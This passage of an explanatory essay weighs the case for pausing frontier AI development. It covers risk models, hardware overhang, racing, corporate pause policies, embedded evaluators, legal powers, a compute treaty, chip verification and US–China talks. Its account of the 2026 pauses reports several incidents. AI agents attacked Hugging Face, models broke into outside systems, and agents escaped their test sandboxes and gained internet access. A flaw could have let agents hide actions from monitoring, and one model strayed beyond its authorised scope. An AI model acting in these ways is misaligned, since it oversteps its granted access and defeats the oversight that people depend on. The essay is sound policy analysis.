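Jones treats the risk from AI as fixed, like the odds in a game of dice. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully people build and test the systems. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, partly because researchers learn so much from today's models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks many years are necessary. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

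Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. He infers a figure from the AI Futures Project's own judgements. In the group's worked example, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The group puts the chance at about 40 per cent if governments cap each company's risk and outside assessors check it. Gan treats these controls as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of the later danger to produce that drop.

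His equation also gives the result of the same pause if research is more or less useful than that.

| Later danger removed by each month of research | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

If research achieves nothing, the pause slightly increases the risk, because people live with the existing systems for another year. Otherwise it greatly reduces the risk, though most of the risks left in the table are still alarming.

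Gan then asks whether a government could promise to limit both danger and delay. His example allows a combined risk from three companies of about 5 per cent a month and a delay of at most 12 months. The most advanced system would be 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. Making it safe enough would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if all computing power were devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he infers, no policy can meet both limits. A government that cannot rule this out has to decide in advance whether to accept more danger or more delay.

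Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he infers. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow the original schedule a year late while putting all their spare computing power into more safety research. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. But customers would get no service for 30 months, and few AI companies could survive that long without sales or government support. If research is as productive as he infers, a less disruptive version needs only 7.5 months of preparation, and customers lose about 4 per cent of the value of five years' service.

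These figures follow from one group's judgement, and other forecasters think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. His model is still useful for showing that a supporter of pausing has to believe both that AI is dangerous and that the research done during the pause will work.

The timing of a pause also matters. In March 2023, Musk, Bengio and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports Amodei's view that models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Researchers had less to learn from them than from later models, and a pause that seemed pointless might have made people less willing to pause again. But waiting for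 better models is also risky. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Gan models it, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a pause that starts slightly late prevents much less of it.

### Does a pause build up unused hardware?

A common objection to pausing is that it creates a "hardware overhang", computing power that developers have not yet used to train more capable models. If companies stop training larger models but chip factories keep running, the first models after the pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it.

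A pause in AI training could lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, if hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. The computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a 16-fold increase every two years. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed to a third each year, effective computing power grows 144-fold in two years. Without a pause, companies would spread that growth over several generations of models, and people could find problems in each one before the next. After a two-year pause, a company might make the whole jump in a single training run. Neural networks advanced suddenly in a similar way around 2012, when researchers began running methods from the 1980s on graphics chips.

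But an overhang does not normally make a capability arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. A company that makes up two years of lost progress in one step is no further ahead than if it had never paused. Researchers have had two more years to study the safety of the older models, but they have no experience with the ones in between. Whether this is better depends on whether they learn more from extra time or from intermediate models.

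The calculation also assumes that companies would keep buying chips they could not use to train better models. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year because they expect those models to earn money. A pause that investors expected to last would slow data centre construction, though a six-month pause might not. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they let the largest permitted training run double every six months, growth would resume at its old rate instead of jumping.

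Gan's policy turns unused hardware into an advantage. In his example, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to follow its original schedule. It can use the rest for safety research, but a regulator would have to stop the company from using them to catch up.

The objection therefore applies strongly to a short pause that covers only training and ends abruptly, but much less to a gradual limit or one that covers chip production. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raises a worse possibility, in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then have no practical way to control those models.

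### Does a pause favour less careful developers?

If only the careful developers pause, others may overtake them. Suppose the leading company's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if released now and 10 per cent after another year's work, while a careless rival's has a 40 per cent chance. The leader should pause for the year if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of finishing first. It may want a lower chance than that if it also fears how the rival would use a working system.

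How long a leading country can pause AI development depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because advancing is harder without a leader to follow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. This result is hardly independent evidence, because its model uses a 12-month catch-up time as an input.

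Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from this. Amodei wants to slow down only as much as the American lead allows, and to protect that lead by restricting chip sales to China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small takes many years, longer than the lead, so the two countries need an agreement. He would pause AI research immediately to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The dispute about China therefore depends on how long it takes to make AI safe, because a country can pause alone for one year but not for ten.

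Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, doubts that the AI race is worth winning. In an ordinary arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but here the winner might be the AI itself. Her argument is decisive for people who think every developer would lose control, but weaker for those who think the leader's precautions would work and the rival's would not.

A pause can also change who develops AI within one country. Bostrom worries that governments would exempt military projects, which might be more secretive, pay more attention to destructive uses and have less able safety researchers. He also fears that enforcing a pause would require a powerful system of control, or that a temporary pause would quietly become permanent. These outcomes are plausible, but they are reasons to design a pause carefully. A pause that covered military projects and had a fixed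 review date would avoid some of them.

### How many lives does delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to make most major diseases curable within five to ten years. If he is right, any delay in developing AI will mean that people die of diseases that could have been cured.

About 62 million people die each year, but a one-year delay would cause that many extra deaths only if superintelligence ended all deaths as soon as it arrived. New treatments need clinical trials, factories and hospitals, and many people die without access to treatments that already exist. Medical researchers could also keep using existing models during a pause on training more capable ones. A year's delay would probably cause a fraction of 62 million extra deaths, though that could still be millions.

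Even the full figure is about 0.75 per cent of the people alive, so if extinction would kill everyone, a year's delay only has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance. This calculation excludes people not yet born.

In Gan's model, if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent at full speed, a 12-month pause lowers it to about 4 per cent. That reduction is eight times what is needed to justify the delay. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as he infers, the chance falls to about 9.25 per cent, and the pause roughly breaks even. If the chance at full speed is below 0.75 per cent, even eliminating it would not save enough lives to offset the full losses from a year's delay. Any extra danger from rivals using the pause to overtake would increase the reduction needed.

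The people harmed by a delay differ systematically from those who benefit from it. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Many 85-year-olds would die during a ten-year wait for a safer system, while a healthy 20-year-old would very probably live to see it.

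## Attempts to control the pace of AI development

By late 2026, AI companies had paused some of their own training, legislatures had passed laws on advanced models, and the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks. Together, these steps had not produced a general slowdown. How much each attempt could achieve depended mostly on who could order a stop and whether the order applied to anyone else.

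### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it introduced stricter safeguards at the same time and continued development.

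The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has similarly let the company adjust its requirements since April 2025 if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

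Both exceptions follow the logic of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. They also release companies from their promises when rivals are close together, when the temptation to cut precautions is greatest. If every company pauses only when it is well ahead, nobody pauses in a close race. A promise to pause if the main rivals do the same would avoid this problem and put a company at little competitive disadvantage. Amodei's proposal that companies agree on limits together is closer to such a promise than Anthropic's own policy.

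Companies can also rewrite their rules when a limit starts to constrain them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, as one of its models approached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. The revision may make the rules stricter, since OpenAI wants them to cover training as well as release, but no outsider has to approve it.

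### The pauses of 2026

Two events led OpenAI to slow down that summer. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

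OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Anthropic also had reason to stop some work, because its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
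| OpenAI | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Claude's break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations and the riskier training environments | Training environments after several weeks |
| OpenAI | A research model's internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 1 October, after 11 days |

The date of 28 August comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, and the details about Anthropic come from its own August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The length of the autumn pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

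OpenAI used the pauses to make repairs. Before restarting in October, it set teams of agents to break out of their own test environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape. The company fixed the flaws and barred internet access. It had already expanded its monitoring in August, which required roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If an automated check flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

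These episodes are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI twice halted some of its most valuable work at short notice and remained a leading developer. But it stopped to fix particular faults, which is easier than waiting until safety research catches up with capabilities. Eleven days is also very short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would help. Neither company paused long enough to find out whether its rivals would wait or overtake it, so the pauses don't show that the industry as a whole will stop.

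OpenAI also controlled the decision to restart training. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks the public had no chance to question the decision. During those weeks METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

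OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales after paying to develop it, but it can still study the model, improve it or use it in research. Shelving a release therefore slows customers' use of AI more than it slows AI development, and it does not protect against an accident inside the company.

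### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei and Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

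Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access to its models on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

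OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more limited. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce is spending six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. METR is assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is analysing models as they train.

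In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

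The programme started badly. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before speaking to an evaluator, which makes access to staff less useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

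Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another problem. Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Nonprofits can avoid that conflict only if their funding comes from someone other than the companies they assess.

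Even the best of these arrangements only lets outsiders inspect and publish, and the company still decides whether to stop. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict what the bank does or close it, while METR can only report what it has found.

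### What the law can stop

Of the main legal instruments, only the European Union's AI Act gives a public authority a clear power to take a general-purpose model off the market.

| Instrument | Main requirement | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, on the EU market |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | No |
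| Illinois SB 315 | Adds independent audits to disclosure | No |
| White House accord | Signatories promise internal controls and an outside auditor | No |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

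Two features limit how much this power can slow development. First, it concerns models on the EU market, so the Commission could stop a company from selling a model in Europe but could hardly stop it from training one in Texas and using it for research there. Second, the fine is based on the previous year's revenue, and revenue in this industry grows too fast for that to be a good deterrent. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a 3 per cent fine would be about $138 million. In the first nine months of 2026 the company took in almost that much every day, so losing its European customers would cost it far more than the fine.

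New York nearly adopted a power of this sort. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops this ban and instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents promptly, much as California's SB 53 does. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

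Disclosure can still affect what companies do, because other people act on the information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to change its conduct, which a reporting law cannot do by itself. But lawsuits are slow and usually follow the harm, so they would be a poor defence against a one-off catastrophe.

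The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary but has had some effect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites it alongside the company's earlier pledge, and OpenAI presented its own programme as a way of keeping to it. But the accord requires less than Altman had promised. OpenAI can give assessors narrower access than employees have and still claim, by measuring itself against the accord, to have kept its word. A weak common standard may improve the behaviour of the worst companies while giving better ones an excuse to do less.

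### A treaty on computing power

A national law can't bind a foreign competitor, so some researchers have drafted an international agreement. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a declared site, where inspectors could check its use.

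These limits are strict. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as much computation as the upper limit allows. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the largest legal training run would cost about $1.4 million.

Sixteen of the same chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. An owner who stayed just below the limit for declaring a cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10²⁴. Because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given capability needs, the draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. It provides for sanctions against countries that break the rules and, as a last resort, for sabotage or force against their facilities.

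No government has adopted the draft, which is useful mainly for showing what a serious limit would involve. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a worldwide ban, and people who share their view of the danger may think the sacrifices are justified. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent could reasonably prefer a much higher threshold, such as the 10²⁷ operations that Aguirre proposes, which would affect only the largest developers.

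### Checking how chips are used

Any such treaty depends on whether countries can catch each other cheating. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched it. Inspectors could also repeat small parts of the run to make sure the record was genuine.

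Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. If a secret run uses a share *f* of a country's declared chips and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one from the secret run is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. Inspectors who sample 300 chips then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was secretly used. If the country secretly uses only 1,000, they need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

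Inspectors cannot sample chips that nobody has declared. They would have to trace those chips from the factory, which is feasible while so few companies make them, but smugglers have already moved Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore recommend several independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A state that defeated one method would still have to defeat the others. They warn that much of this technology has yet to be built or tested under attack. Governments could start funding that work before agreeing on any limit, because without it they would have to negotiate a limit they could not check.

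### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, which would have to lead such an agreement, have begun to talk about AI, but not about the pace of its development. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the two official statements, which are nearly identical except for what they call the technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

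Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency reported a broader statement by Xi about keeping AI under human control. In 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower commitment about the use of nuclear weapons.

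None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. In his speech at the same summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Shared testing methods would also help if the two governments ever wanted to define which models were too dangerous to train.

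But in the trust dilemma, a state needs to know whether its rival is holding back, and an incident channel does not show this. The United States is also trying to control China's pace directly. It tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The restrictions may preserve the American lead, which Amodei wants to use as time for safety work. They also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, outside the small group of suppliers that monitoring would depend on.

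### Who should decide

A few executives and officials made almost all of these decisions. Polls suggest that the public would choose a slower pace. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64 per cent thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never create it, while only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such a restriction, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion. But Gallup had a similar result in a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with keeping the United States ahead of China in technology, in which 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

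These are large majorities, but the questions were easy because respondents did not have to say how many years they would wait, or whether they would still wait if it delayed a cure for their own illness or if China kept developing AI. Most people in the Gallup survey also wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and a government may have to choose between waiting and pursuing that lead.

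A citizens' assembly is better suited to that sort of choice. Organisers select members by lot to reflect the population, and the members hear experts on several sides and discuss the subject for days before making recommendations. Belgium convened 60 people for three weekends in 2024 to consider the future of AI in Europe. Their report was advisory, and they had no power over which AI systems companies trained.

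How politicians treat a citizens' assembly's recommendations depends on what they have promised to do with them. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed. In France, 150 citizens proposed 149 climate measures in 2020, but the government weakened or dropped a large share of them, disappointing many supporters. An assembly on the pace of AI would probably need a precise question, such as whether to cap training runs for five years, and a legislature that had agreed in advance to vote on the answer.

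National deliberation also leaves most people out. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population. If they agreed on a pace after consulting all their citizens, the other four fifths of humanity would live with a decision they had no part in. A global assembly could at least show whether other countries want the same thing, but it would have no power over AI companies.

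### What enforcement would cost

A limit on AI computing requires more surveillance when inspectors have to find smaller violations. A training site with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Satellites can see its buildings and cooling equipment, so inspectors could find it without watching anyone's private life. MIRI's draft requires owners to declare clusters starting at 16 chips, which use about 22 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for one electric car. To find a cluster that small, inspectors would need purchase records, informers and sometimes the right to search a building.

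Limits on AI are harder to inspect than limits on nuclear material. Making plutonium or enriched uranium requires specialised facilities, so nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites. AI development is closer to this now than it will be if the amount of computation it needs keeps falling. That favours starting early with a limit that covers only the largest sites, though such a limit may have to become more intrusive every few years to keep working. Restrictions on research are even more troubling, because enforcing them means monitoring what scientists study and write. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, say that it needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

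The form of the limit affects who gains that power. If a government licenses a few companies to continue and stops the rest, the licensed companies escape competition, and officials gain influence over the most capable AI in the country. If the cap applies to everyone, including armies and intelligence agencies, no one legally gains a more powerful system, but the inspectors still have a great deal of authority. Chips that inspectors could switch off remotely would increase that authority, because the same control could shut down a rival's hospitals or an opposition newspaper.

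Some of these risks are manageable. A shutdown could require approval from officials in more than one country, courts could review searches, and the inspectors' powers could expire unless legislatures renewed them. Each safeguard makes enforcement slower or easier to obstruct. Under MIRI's scheme, a country might block a shutdown to protect its citizens from abuse or to hide a forbidden training run, and the other members would have to judge which before any such run finished.
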